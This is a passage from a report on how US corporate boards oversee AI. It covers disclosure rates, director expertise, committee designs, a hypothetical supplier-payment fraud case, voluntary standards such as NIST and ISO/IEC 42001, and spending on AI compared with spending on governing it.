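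Broader measures require more judgment from the reader. According to Citigroup's proxy statement, its technology committee "reviews trends that may affect the Company's strategy", including AI, and oversees information from management about its generative AI policies. The second duty is clearly oversight, but researchers might disagree about whether to count a company that disclosed only the first. EY found that some companies merely list AI among the many risks their boards oversee, while a few give it its own section.

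The choice of test can also change the trend. BCLP's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies that explicitly identified AI as a matter for board oversight rose from 3.2% in 2023 to more than 20% in 2025. An earlier ISS-Corporate study, Nikitas's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, found that about 15% of the index provided "some disclosure" on the subject. Disclosure has grown more than sixfold if the starting point is 3.2%, but by less than half if it is 15%.

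Companies often disclose board oversight of AI without disclosing an AI policy, or the reverse. In the S&P 100, 54 companies disclosed oversight, 45 disclosed a policy and 28 disclosed both. That leaves 26 with oversight alone, 17 with a policy alone and 29 with neither. If the two disclosures were unrelated, about 24 companies would have made both, so the link between them is weak.

Comparisons between industries also depend on whether they use counts or rates. ISS found that five sectors (industrials, information technology, consumer discretionary, financials and health care) supplied nearly three-quarters of the companies disclosing oversight, and warned of a "governance vacuum" in energy, utilities and materials. But those five sectors contain most listed companies. Suljanovic found that utilities and information technology had among the highest disclosure rates, while only about 5% of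 companies in financials and health care disclosed board oversight. The low rate among financial companies is the more worrying finding, because the law already regulates how lenders and insurers make decisions about people.

### Counting experts by company or by director

Figures for AI expertise vary even more, partly because some are percentages of companies and others are percentages of directors. If every company had a board of 11 with one AI expert, 100% of companies would have an expert, but only 9% of directors would be experts.

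In EY's 2026 figures for the S&P 500, 37% of companies cited a director's AI experience, but only 5% of all directors in the index were cited for it, up from 1% in 2022, according to Henderson and Smith. Boards average 10.7 directors, so the index has about 5,350 seats, and 5% is about 270 directors at 185 companies. Most of these boards therefore have only one director with AI experience.

The Conference Board found that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. One heading in its announcement calls the figure a share of companies, but 2.7% of S&P 500 companies would be only 13 or 14, far fewer than EY found in 2022.

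| Counted by | Group | Companies with at least one expert | Directors with expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | 16% | – |
| Suljanovic, from ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, 2025 | 31% | – |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, December 2025 | – | 2.7% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 | 35% | – |
| Henderson and Smith, for EY | S&P 500, 2026 | 37% | 5% |

Company size makes less difference to whether a board has a director with AI skills than to whether it says it oversees AI. The share of companies with such a director is a little over twice as high in the S&P 500 as among smaller companies, and barely higher in the Fortune 100 than in the S&P 500. The definition of AI skills makes much more difference. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) used ISS data from June 2026 and found that 68% of S&P 500 companies had at least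 one non-executive director with AI skills, and that about a fifth of all non-executive directors had them. EY's data for the same index, which run to late July, show 37% of companies and 5% of directors.

ISS's own figure for the S&P 500 was 31% for 2025 and more than doubled in about a year. Recruitment cannot explain the rise, because Morgan Stanley found that 62% of the directors with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, about the same share as among directors in general. Either ISS began to accept weaker evidence of skill, or companies rewrote their descriptions of directors they already had. Companies had a reason to rewrite them, because in October 2025 ISS added a question about the number of directors with AI skills to the governance scores it sells to investors, according to *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore* (2025).

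According to EY, most of the companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies in 2025 did so for existing directors. The experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Both can be useful to a board, but only experience developing software is likely to help a director notice omissions in a technical report.

Few directors have AI expertise under a strict definition. MSCI's *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI* used an AI model to classify 24,035 directors of companies around the world in March 2024. It estimated that 2.4% had direct AI expertise, excluding those who knew only about related matters such as data privacy. The Conference Board's figure is similar but covers a different group of companies.

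In ISS's January data, more than half of the companies with an AI-skilled director had only one. Of the 3,048 companies, 128 were in the five leading sectors and had two or more AI-skilled directors. A board with a single expert loses its AI expertise when that person leaves, and until then the other directors may find it easy to defer to the expert.

### What directors say about their own skills

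Directors are less confident about their boards' AI skills than the biographies suggest. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of American public companies, 71% chose AI when asked to pick up to three skills their board needed to strengthen. But only 27% rated specialized expertise, such as AI, cybersecurity or sustainability, as very important in their next recruit, compared with 81% for fitting in with the board's culture.

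These answers can be consistent, though PwC calls them a disconnect. A board that fills one seat every year or two may prefer to train all its members rather than give the seat to a specialist, and some directors who want AI skills may not care about the other specialties in the question. The Conference Board's survey of 130 executives, mostly at American public companies, gives this reading some support. In it, 26% said their company would focus on AI education for the board or on improving AI skills, and 21% planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. Neither share is large, given that only 23% thought their board was highly fluent in AI.

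PwC's other answers make the charitable reading harder to defend. Fifty-five percent of directors thought at least one colleague on their board should be replaced. Of those who gave reasons, 39% cited insufficient expertise, up from 21% in 2025. Yet only 36% of directors who wanted someone replaced said their board considered skill gaps in succession planning. The emphasis on culture could also make oversight worse if boards use it to avoid candidates who ask awkward questions. Enron's audit committee had enough expertise but too few members who asked such questions.

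### Companies name the risk more often than the overseer

Disclosure of AI as a risk has grown much faster than disclosure of oversight. The Conference Board found that 12% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2023 and 83% in 2025. *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* (Quirós, Cole and Mayo, 2026) gives a lower figure of 72%, which probably comes from an earlier set of filings.

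About 415 of the 500 companies in the index (83%) told investors that AI could hurt their business. Only about 110 disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025, so at least 305 companies disclosed the risk without disclosing that the board oversaw it.

The law gives companies more reason to disclose AI as a risk than to say that their board oversees it. A company that leaves out a material risk may be sued when the harm occurs, and a warning in the annual report is a useful defense, so lawyers tend to list risks generously. A specific statement about board oversight offers less protection and creates a legal risk if it is false. The 83% figure shows that companies and their lawyers have noticed AI, but it is weak evidence of how seriously they take it.

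Some of the warnings are also brief. Among the Fortune 100 companies in EY's study, 89% mentioned AI as a risk in 2025, but only 36% treated it as a separate risk factor, up from 14% a year earlier. The other companies that mentioned AI did so under a different heading, such as cybersecurity or competition.

### Whether silence means neglect

When a company discloses nothing about AI oversight, ISS cannot tell whether its board ignores AI or discusses it at every meeting. ISS STOXX's *Governance QualityScore Methodology and Research Process* (2026) says that the scores use only disclosed data, with no estimates. ISS also announced its question about board oversight of AI after most companies had filed their 2025 proxy statements, so those companies did not know that silence would affect their scores. The next ISS count may therefore rise sharply even if boards do not change how they oversee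 AI.

By contrast, EY cautioned in its study of cybersecurity disclosures in 2024 that companies may do things they do not disclose. For example, EY found that the share of Fortune 100 companies disclosing an outside cybersecurity adviser rose from 43% in 2023 to 87% in 2024, probably because the SEC's rule prompted companies to mention advisers they already had.

Surveys likewise suggest that much AI governance goes unreported. In April 2026 Morgan Stanley surveyed 200 executives involved in AI governance at companies worldwide with revenue above $100 million. Just under half said their company had fully assigned responsibility for AI among its departments, senior executives and board, and another 45% said this was in progress. The first figure alone is several times ISS's 8%.

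The contrast is greater for policies. In the *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 98% of 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion said their company had a formal AI governance policy. Only 9% of the companies in ISS's sample disclosed one, and even in the S&P 100 only 45% did. Most large companies probably have a policy that outsiders cannot read.

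People who run AI governance have an interest in reporting that it exists, so these surveys may overstate it. In EY's survey, 47% of respondents said their company had at some point bypassed its AI governance to meet a deadline, and 26% said it could not detect unauthorized AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in its systems. EY (2026) concluded that controls were not keeping up with the technology. Having a policy also does not show that the board is involved, since managers can write one without the directors seeing it.

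Disclosing AI oversight does not prove that a board carries it out. Of the 80 Fortune 100 companies in the sample, about 38 cited AI in their account of risk oversight. Only 13 described how managers report to the directors on AI, and only seven said anything about how often. These proxy statements seldom show whether the directors receive general assurances, like Equifax's strict policy on security fixes, or figures that would reveal a problem.

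The share of American boards that give AI regular attention is therefore probably well above 8%, but nobody has measured it. A better study would ask a random sample of companies for the agendas of their board and committee meetings. The New York Stock Exchange did something similar in 1976, when it telephoned 150 companies about their audit committees.

### The pace compared with cybersecurity

EY began counting AI disclosures in 2024, using questions similar to those in its cybersecurity series and the same list of very large companies. The table compares the first two years of its AI figures with the first and latest years of its cybersecurity figures.

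| Fortune 100 companies that disclose | AI, 2024 | AI, 2025 | Cybersecurity, 2018 | Cybersecurity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee responsible for the subject | 11% | 40% | 76% | 96% |
| Expertise in at least one director's biography | 23% | 35% | 34% | 74% |
| How management reports to the board | 6% | 16% | 51% | 100% |
| How often management reports | 5% | 9% | 34% | 99% |
| The subject as a factor in executives' pay | 25% | 31% | 1% | 10% |

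Boards may have taken on cybersecurity as quickly as they are taking on AI, but EY's cybersecurity figures start too late to show whether they did. The share of boards with a committee responsible for AI rose by 29 percentage points in one year, while the share for cybersecurity took seven years to rise by 20. However, the cybersecurity share started at 76%, which left little room for growth. EY began that series seven years after the SEC's staff first issued guidance on the subject, and by then most boards had already given the job to a committee.

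Directors' biographies allow a fairer comparison, because AI has now reached the level where the cybersecurity data begin. In 2025, 35% of companies had at least one director whose biography mentioned AI. The figure for cybersecurity was 34% in 2018, so AI is about seven years behind on this measure. Cybersecurity's share rose 12 points in the year after 2018, the same as AI's latest gain.

AI oversight is furthest behind on reporting to directors. In 2018, long before any rule required it, a third of these companies disclosed something about how often managers reported to the board on cybersecurity. In 2025, only 9% did so for AI. Boards seem to have announced who is responsible for AI before deciding, or at least before disclosing, what that person or committee will be told.

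Executive pay is the exception, since companies were three times as likely to mention AI as cybersecurity among the factors they considered in setting it. Many of these companies are probably rewarding executives for adopting AI, which gives those executives a reason to describe its progress favorably to the board.

Cybersecurity disclosure also had help from an SEC rule. The share of companies disclosing how often managers reported on cybersecurity rose from 77% in 2023 to 99% in 2025, after the rule took effect. The SEC's chairman opposes a similar rule for AI, so pressure to disclose will have to come from investors and rating firms such as ISS. They can reach the largest companies fairly easily, but they give far less attention to the roughly 2,400 smaller companies that disclosed nothing in ISS's count.

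## How boards assign AI to committees and what those committees do, 2024 to 2026

Boards can keep AI oversight with the full board, assign it to the audit committee, create a technology committee, or divide it among several committees.

### The four designs

*How Boards Can Enhance Technology Oversight to Unlock Potential* (Henderson, Smith and Edgerton, 2025) compares these designs using EY's interviews with directors and executives at 18 large companies. It covers technology in general, but boards face much the same choice with AI.

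Full board oversight suits a company where technology affects most decisions, or where every director understands it well. One industrial company dissolved its technology committee and returned the work to the full board, partly because all the directors had become interested. However, full boards have limited time, with the average S&P 500 board meeting about seven times a year, and no particular director is responsible for reading the technical papers.

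Boards that assign AI to a committee most often choose the audit committee. A technology committee gives directors more time with the managers who run the systems. One financial company tested the idea with a task force of three directors who met the chief information officer every month, and made it a formal committee after a year. Technology committees add coordination work and can be hard to abolish, so one board arranged for its committee to dissolve once it had overseen a set of planned projects.

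Other boards divide AI oversight among several committees. At one insurer, the audit and risk committee oversees technology risk, the finance committee oversees spending on digital projects, and a third committee oversees technology acquisitions. Each committee handles the part it understands best, but they can all miss a problem that involves more than one of them. If the insurer bought a company that used faulty hiring software, the acquisitions committee might look only at the purchase price, and the risk committee might never hear about the software.

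### How common each design is

Of the S&P 100 companies that disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025, 63% gave it to a committee and 37% to the full board, according to Wenger. By contrast, 58% of the audit committee members who responded to a survey for Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report 2025* (2025) said that AI oversight fell mostly to the full board, as Accounting Today's *Audit committees eye cybersecurity, risk management* reports. Only 20% said the audit committee had the main responsibility, up from 14% a year earlier. Wenger counted what very large companies wrote in their proxy statements, while Deloitte asked directors where the work was done. Full board oversight may also be the default at companies that have not yet made a decision.

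According to EY, 32 Fortune 100 companies named a committee to oversee AI. Audit committees received 44% of the assignments, and no other type received more than 15%. These percentages fit a total of 39 assignments, so several companies probably divided the work between committees.

Technology committees are still unusual. Henderson and Smith found them on 17% of S&P 500 boards in 2026, up from 10% in 2018. An earlier study by Henderson and colleagues found them on 13% in 2025 and 7% in 2018. Because the two studies' figures for 2018 also differ, the apparent four-point rise from 2025 to 2026 probably comes from a change in counting. In 2025 these committees were most common at financial companies (22%) and information technology companies (20%). Their charters vary widely, and those at information technology companies mostly deal with cybersecurity, so having a technology committee does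 not always mean that a board oversees AI.

### Meta, Citigroup, Lockheed Martin and Republic Services

Meta's board has moved at least part of its AI oversight to the committee that also oversees the company's accounts. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) had given a different committee "principal responsibility" for helping the board oversee product compliance, including "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". That committee also oversaw Meta's compliance with its privacy program. In 2025 the board restructured its committees, creating an audit and privacy committee and a risk and strategy committee, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). When a shareholder asked in 2026 for a report on the data Meta uses for AI, the board replied that its audit and privacy committee provided oversight, according to Boardroom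 Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting*.

In 2025 Citigroup's technology committee oversaw generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, according to Wenger. Banks also use older kinds of models to score borrowers and detect fraud, and errors in those can harm customers more. Citigroup's directors would need to make sure a committee oversees those models too.

Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons and aircraft, divides the work. In 2025 its full board kept "primary oversight" and three committees each took a part:

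- the audit committee discussed the use of AI in finance, accounting and auditing;
- the classified business and security committee assessed AI in secret programs;
- the governance committee oversaw a sustainability plan that included training AI developers in ethical principles.

Secrecy is a good reason for a separate committee, since only directors with a security clearance can hear the details. But the other directors then have to trust their colleagues' judgment on some of the company's most dangerous uses of AI.

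Republic Services, a waste collection company, is a more ordinary user of AI. *Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America* (Chen, 2026) summarizes the company's March 2026 proxy statement. The board oversees AI along with an Investment Steering Committee and an AI Governance Team, each with its own oversight and approval duties. The company has had a policy on using AI since 2024, trains selected employees in it, and planned a "deep dive" for directors in 2026. This arrangement is sensible for a company that doesn't sell AI. A deep dive teaches directors how the company uses AI, but they would also need regular figures to notice problems between sessions.

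### The case for and against the audit committee

The audit committee already has the powers needed to oversee AI, including private meetings with the auditors and money for its own advisers. A new technology committee has these only if the board grants them.

An audit committee has to deal with some AI even if another committee takes the lead, because AI is entering companies' accounting. PwC's *Your Q1 audit committee guide* (2026) warns that ordinary accounting software may already contain AI features that nobody at the company thinks of as an AI project. About a third of finance leaders told PwC they were using AI across many areas of finance.

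The main objection to giving AI to the audit committee is workload. In most S&P 500 companies, that committee already has primary responsibility for cybersecurity. A committee that meets eight times a year for three hours has 24 hours in all. If it spends 45 minutes a quarter on cybersecurity and another 45 on AI, the two take six hours a year, or a quarter of its time, while the accounts still need as much review as before.

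Henderson and colleagues add that an audit committee may concentrate on a technology's risks and neglect its opportunities. EY found some support for the worry about focus, since companies described AI oversight more fully when a committee other than audit was responsible. Those committees' charters were also more likely to include AI oversight. But companies that depend heavily on AI may be more likely to choose a specialist committee, and they would have more to say about AI whichever committee was responsible.

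Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI And What It Means* (2026) reports on a Center for Audit Quality survey of audit firm partners. Two-thirds said that audit committees had raised the use of AI on their own initiative in the past year, compared with 47% for cybersecurity and 33% for controls over financial reporting. The lower figure for financial controls does not show that AI is displacing the accounts, because the accounts come before the committee every quarter whether or not anyone raises them.

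The committees' interest in AI has not yet led to mature oversight. In Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, which surveyed nearly 250 committee members, 82% described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited. Only 6% of the audit partners called AI governance at their largest client advanced, while 40% said the structures existed but were incomplete or inconsistently applied, and 46% said governance was at an early stage. Audit firms have an interest in reporting these gaps because they hope to sell services to fill them, but the committee members rated their own oversight no more favorably.

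No known published study compares AI failures under the different designs. The most reasonable arrangement for a large company is probably for the audit committee to oversee controls, testing and incidents, and for the full board or a technology committee to decide where the company should use AI. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) recommends a similar split, with the pay committee overseeing AI's effects on staff and bonuses and the nominating committee overseeing the directors' own skills.

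The committees then have to share information with one another. For example, Textron, an aerospace and defense company, is basing 5% of its annual bonus plan on AI adoption from 2026, according to Chen. Directors who reward managers for adopting AI quickly should know whether another committee has heard about accidents.

### What the committee should receive

A committee needs a report in much the same format every quarter so that members can see what has changed. The table lists five things the report should contain, each with a weaker substitute that a busy committee might accept.

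| Item | What directors need to see | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every AI system, ranked by the harm it could do, with a named manager responsible for each | The number of AI projects |
| Test results | Error rates against a limit that the company set in advance, and who ran the tests | "All systems passed review" |
| Incidents | What went wrong, the cost, the control that failed, and how long it took to notice | Only the incidents that reached the press |
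| Exceptions to policy | Systems that skipped a required step, who allowed it, and when the permission ends | Confirmation that a policy exists |
| Reliance on vendors | Which important tasks depend on each supplier, and how the company would manage without it | A list of contracts |

The inventory comes first because a company can't test systems it doesn't know about. It is also the hardest step to complete, since employees can start using AI tools without permission and suppliers can add AI to software the company already owns. Ranking the systems keeps the list usable, because a tool that rejects job applicants needs a page but one that drafts advertisements may need only a line.

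Committees should expect AI test results to include some failures. In EY's 2026 survey of large public companies, 92% of those that put AI systems through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment, according to Neely. A committee that hears of no problems for a year should ask how thorough the testing was.

PwC warns against relying on measures of activity, such as how many employees use AI or how much text it processes. High usage may reflect experiments or even misuse. Activity measures are also unreliable for judging risk, because a company can train thousands of employees without learning whether its systems work.

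The audit partners' survey suggests what directors could question managers about. Asked about the most significant problems with AI-related controls at their largest client, 33% of partners cited too little in-house expertise, 27% poor input data, and 26% inadequate records of how models reach their decisions. Any of these problems can make the rest of the report unreliable.

### A payment agent, from the management committee to the board

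Suppose the machinery maker whose clerk recorded a sale too early now wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent will match each invoice to an order and a delivery record, then send the money.

The finance department takes the plan to a management committee on AI, which includes people from security, legal and risk. The committee ranks the agent as high risk because it can move money. Staff who did not build it run it on 10,000 old invoices, and it makes mistakes on 40, fewer than the clerks did. They also send it 50 forged invoices, and it pays six. The management committee approves the agent on the condition that a person approves any payment above $10,000 and that someone telephones a supplier before the company changes that supplier's bank details.

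Finance wants to start before the quarter ends, but the telephone checks aren't ready. A manager waives them for a month, and nobody follows up when the month is over. A fraudster posing as a bolt supplier writes in with new bank details. The company owes the real supplier $9,000 every working day. Over six weeks, the agent sends the fraudster 30 payments totaling $270,000, each below the $10,000 limit, before the real supplier asks for its money.

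Staff now have to stop the agent, because they cannot tell which other bank details are false. If it pays out $1 million a day and takes five days to switch off, it will send another $5 million before anyone has checked. Such a delay is realistic, since Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that had exceeded its cost limits. Overspending is less urgent than fraud, but a company that has never practiced stopping its AI may be slow in both cases.

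The loss is about 0.01% of the company's revenue, so the audit committee will not be concerned if the report gives only the amount. The report should also show that a manager waived a control, that the waiver expired unnoticed, and how long the agent took to stop. The committee can then ask how many other agents can pay small sums with no limit on the daily total. It should ask internal audit rather than finance, because finance granted the waiver. The full board may need to decide how much money any agent can move in a day without a person's approval.

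According to Neely, 91% of the companies in EY's survey were testing or using AI agents, and roughly half of those companies had not updated their governance to deal with the agents.

The payment agent affects the accounts, so the external auditor may test the controls around it, which helps the board. If the company instead used AI to rank job applicants, American law would still forbid discrimination, but no federal rule would require an outsider to test the tool. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of some hiring tools, but elsewhere the committee would usually have to ask for one.

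### What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 add

Two voluntary documents can save a company from inventing all this itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions:

- *Govern* means assigning responsibility, writing policies and keeping an inventory of systems.
- *Map* means working out what a system will do and whom it could harm.
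- *Measure* means testing it, with help from people who did not build it.
- *Manage* means deciding whether the risk is acceptable, watching the system in use and being able to switch it off.

A machinery maker that followed the NIST framework would have planned how to stop the payment agent before turning it on. But NIST does not check whether anyone follows the framework, so a company can claim to follow it based only on its own judgment.

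ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, goes further because a company can seek a certificate. The standard requires the company to manage AI through policies, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by top management, and to repeat and improve them. An outside certification firm reads the company's documents, then visits to check whether staff follow them. The company must fix any serious gap the firm finds before it can receive the certificate.

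Neither is equivalent to the auditor's opinion that section 404(b) of Sarbanes-Oxley requires.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Auditor's opinion on financial controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | A certification firm that the company hires | The external auditor, which the audit committee appoints |
| Subject of the check | Whatever the company chooses | The management system, within limits the company sets | All the important controls over the accounts |
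| Frequency | No set frequency | A full audit every three years, with a smaller one at least yearly | Every year |
| What investors see | The company's own statement | A certificate, if the company publishes it | A published opinion, including any material weakness |
| Who oversees the checker | Nobody | An accreditation body, if the firm is accredited | The PCAOB |

Before relying on an ISO certificate, directors should above all check its scope, which the company sets. A retailer could obtain a certificate for the team that runs its chatbot and leave out the system that sets its employees' shifts. A certificate also covers how a company manages AI, so it does not guarantee that any particular model is accurate or fair.

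Accountants can judge controls against a fairly clear outcome: whether a material error could get into the accounts. AI has no such single outcome, because a hiring tool, a chatbot and a payment agent fail in different ways. An outside opinion on a company's AI as a whole would therefore be vague. Opinions on whether individual high-risk systems stay within limits set in advance are more practical, and a board could commission them now.

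### Boards with one AI expert

A single expert can help other directors understand a technical report and notice what it leaves out. Investors told Henderson and colleagues that adding an expert may not be the best approach, and that they look more at how the whole board learns and gets outside advice. Directors questioned how long an executive's technical knowledge stays current. Technology executives feared that a narrow specialist would start managing their work for them.

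Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that some boards now assign particular directors to oversee AI. Those directors are responsible for the oversight, but the whole board still makes the decisions and shares liability for them.

Companies can also count the wrong person as the expert. *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways* (Morrison, 2025) lists qualifications from EY's review, including a chief executive's own AI growth projects. That experience is real, but the board is supposed to oversee those projects. The committee would get a more independent view from an adviser it hires itself and can talk to without managers present.

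### Directors' own use of AI

According to PwC, 40% of directors said in 2026 that they used AI in their oversight work, up from 35% a year earlier. In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 99% of executives thought the board should be using AI.

Directors mostly use AI to summarize long papers, but some have found other uses. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director at a company that makes many acquisitions who asks an AI to argue against every deal, so that no colleague has the awkward job of doing it. Lloyds Banking Group uses an AI agent to help plan agendas and analyze issues before meetings. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI called SKAI a vote on its board, though the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law.

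Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that AI will narrow the gap between what managers and directors know, and that courts and investors may come to expect more of directors as a result. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards. AI can help directors find facts buried in a 400-page board pack, or public facts they have no time to look for, but not facts that managers leave out. For example, an AI summary of the papers McKesson's directors received in 1937 would have shown that the company was doing well.

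Legal expectations also seem unlikely to rise soon in Delaware, where carelessness is not enough for liability. The more immediate danger is that directors read only the summary. In PwC's 2026 survey, 35% of directors said one of their main concerns about AI was that overreliance on it would weaken human judgment. Boards also need rules on which tools may handle confidential papers. Jørgensen cites a July 2026 Deloitte study that found most public companies had no AI policy specifically for the board.

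### The five questions applied to AI

Some of the largest companies state clearly who is responsible for overseeing AI, but most others do not. A board can reassign that responsibility from a committee whenever it chooses, as Meta's did. Companies most often give the responsibility to the audit committee, but they are less likely to write it into the charter when they do so than when they choose another committee.

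Directors admit to a lack of expertise more readily than to any other weakness. In Deloitte's latest survey, 70% of audit committee members chose technology, including AI, as the skill that would most improve their committee, though no stock exchange requires any member to have it.

Information reaches boards irregularly. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* reports that finding from a global survey. Boards don't need to discuss AI at every meeting, but no regular report like the quarterly accounts ensures that they discuss it at all, and they have no agreed set of figures to compare from year to year.

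Companies can mostly choose whether to have their AI independently checked. The external auditor covers AI where it affects the accounts. Beyond that, a company can rely on internal audit, seek a certificate, hire a specialist, or do none of these, and investors often cannot tell which it has chosen.

A listed company has no general duty to announce an AI failure. It must report material cybersecurity incidents and correct false accounts, and an AI failure may cause either. But a model that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants might cause neither, and the public might learn of it only from a lawsuit. According to Neely, 36% of the large companies in EY's survey had experienced an AI incident with material negative effects.

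## Spending on AI and spending on governing it, 2022 to 2026

Companies spend far more on AI than on governing it, as expected, since checking a system normally costs less than building it. The size of the gap is much less certain. Depending on which published figures are used, the world spends either $10,000 or about $12 on AI for every dollar it spends on governance.

### Data centers, company AI budgets and governance software

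In November 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend $4 trillion on AI in 2027, 47.5% more than in 2026. Much of that spending is outside ordinary companies' AI budgets. Infrastructure, which includes servers, chips and rented computing power, makes up 59% of the total. The rise in spending on AI servers, from $527.6 billion to $957.2 billion, comes from cloud companies building data centers.

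The table separates this investment from other buyers' spending. Its first two rows use the breakdown of Gartner's November forecast in *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The other rows come from Gartner's announcements earlier in the year.

| What the money buys | World spending in 2026 | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | $1,563 billion | Mostly cloud companies and other technology suppliers |
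| All other AI products and services | $1,183 billion | Companies of every kind, including technology suppliers |
| AI models and platforms alone | $64 billion | The organizations that use them |
| Products for securing AI | $2.8 billion | The organizations that use them |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million or $492 million | The organizations that use them |

No row shows what ordinary companies spend on AI. The $1,183 billion figure includes purchases by technology suppliers, and the $64 billion figure, which Gartner published in July 2026, leaves out spending on consultants and on the AI inside everyday business software.

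AI's smaller share of companies' own information technology (IT) budgets confirms that data centers dominate the total. Gartner's AI figure for 2026 equals 43% of the $6.37 trillion that Gartner expects the world to spend on IT that year, although the two forecasts may not count the same things. In a 2026 IBM survey reported by People Matters, technology executives put AI at just under 15% of their IT budgets in 2025, rising to nearly 25% by 2027.

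Forecasts of AI spending also change quickly. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) expected $3.34 trillion of AI spending in 2027, and by November it expected $4.05 trillion. That increase would lower any ratio of governance spending to total AI spending for 2027 by almost a fifth, even if no company changed its plans for governance.

Gartner's figures for governance cover only AI governance platforms, software that keeps a list of a company's AI systems, checks them against policies and laws, and collects evidence for regulators. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put spending on these platforms at $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030, which implies growth of about 19% a year. In August, Gartner (2026) put 2026 spending at $275 million and forecast 68% growth in 2027. The definition may have changed, since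 IT-Online's version of the February announcement describes the $492 million as spending on "AI data governance". Gartner advises both buyers and sellers of such software.

The $275 million is 0.01% of total AI spending. That percentage is nearly meaningless, because it compares spending on one type of software with a total that includes the world's data centers, and it leaves out the cost of everyone who works on governance. The same $275 million is 0.4% of the $64 billion for models and platforms.

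Gartner's November forecast also puts spending on "AI cybersecurity" at $51 billion in 2026, but most of that is probably for security tools that use AI, since Gartner's August estimate for products that protect AI systems was only $2.8 billion.

### The share of AI budgets that goes to governance

In 2022 few companies had much spending on AI governance to count. According to IBM's *Responsibility for AI Ethics Shifts from Tech Silo to Broader Executive Champions*, 79% of chief executives said they were prepared to put AI ethics into practice, but fewer than a quarter of organizations had acted.

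*The AI ethics trust engine*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in October 2025, gives the best-known estimate of the share of AI spending that goes to governance. The institute and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics surveyed 915 executives in 19 countries, about 15% of them in North America. The executives reported that their companies spent 7% of their AI budgets on AI ethics in 2024 and expected to spend 8.6% in 2025. The survey counted training, tools, staff, outside consultants and research as ethics spending. The lowest quarter of companies spent 5% or less, and the highest quarter spent 10% or more. IBM sells governance software and consulting, so it benefits if readers conclude that their competitors are spending heavily.

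Executives had forecast only 4.3% for 2024, and IBM's researchers stress that companies keep exceeding their own predictions. The forecast came from one survey and the 7% from another a year later, so unless the same companies answered both, some of the difference may come from who responded or how they understood "AI ethics".

There are two other reasons to doubt the 7% figure. First, only 37% of the organizations had even partly adopted an inventory of their AI projects, and only 35% had a dedicated team. A company that spends 7% of its AI budget on governance should be able to list its AI systems. Second, Particle News reports that 85% of organizations in IBM's 2026 survey lacked a real-time view of their AI spending. A yearly total is easier to produce, but executives who cannot follow their AI spending are probably guessing at the share that goes to ethics.

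The survey and the software forecast are also hard to reconcile. If the buyers of AI models and platforms spent another 8.6% of that $64 billion on governance, that would come to $5.5 billion, 20 times Gartner's August figure for governance platforms. Salaries and consultants could account for the difference, but nobody has measured worldwide spending on them.

### What governance staff say about their budgets

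The IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. In *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, Fuelle and Sentinella (2025) found that 64% considered their organization's AI governance budget insufficient, 18% considered it sufficient, and the rest were unsure. Satisfaction depended heavily on the size of the budget.

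| Yearly AI governance budget | Insufficient | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100,000 | 64% | 12% |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 70% | 23% |
| $1 million to $4.9 million | 55% | 27% |
| More than $5 million | 31% | 62% |

People who work in a field rarely think it has too much money, and the study did not survey their finance chiefs. The IAPP also offers a certificate in AI governance, and its partner in the study, Credo AI, sells governance software. Still, 62% of respondents with the largest budgets called them sufficient, so respondents did not automatically say they needed more money.

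On average, respondents expected their organizations to need 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year. Large companies raise that average, and 78% of organizations expected to need between one and ten. Only ten of the 671 respondents said they would need no additional staff. The survey took place before most companies began using AI agents, so their needs have probably grown.

Much of the work of governing AI has gone to people who already had another job. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that more than 80% of privacy professionals had taken on duties outside privacy, in areas that included AI governance. Yet the median privacy budget stayed at $375,000 for the third year in a row, according to the IAPP's summary of the report. At many companies, then, privacy staff either did less privacy work to make time for AI or did more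 work on the same budget.

### Security and audit as yardsticks

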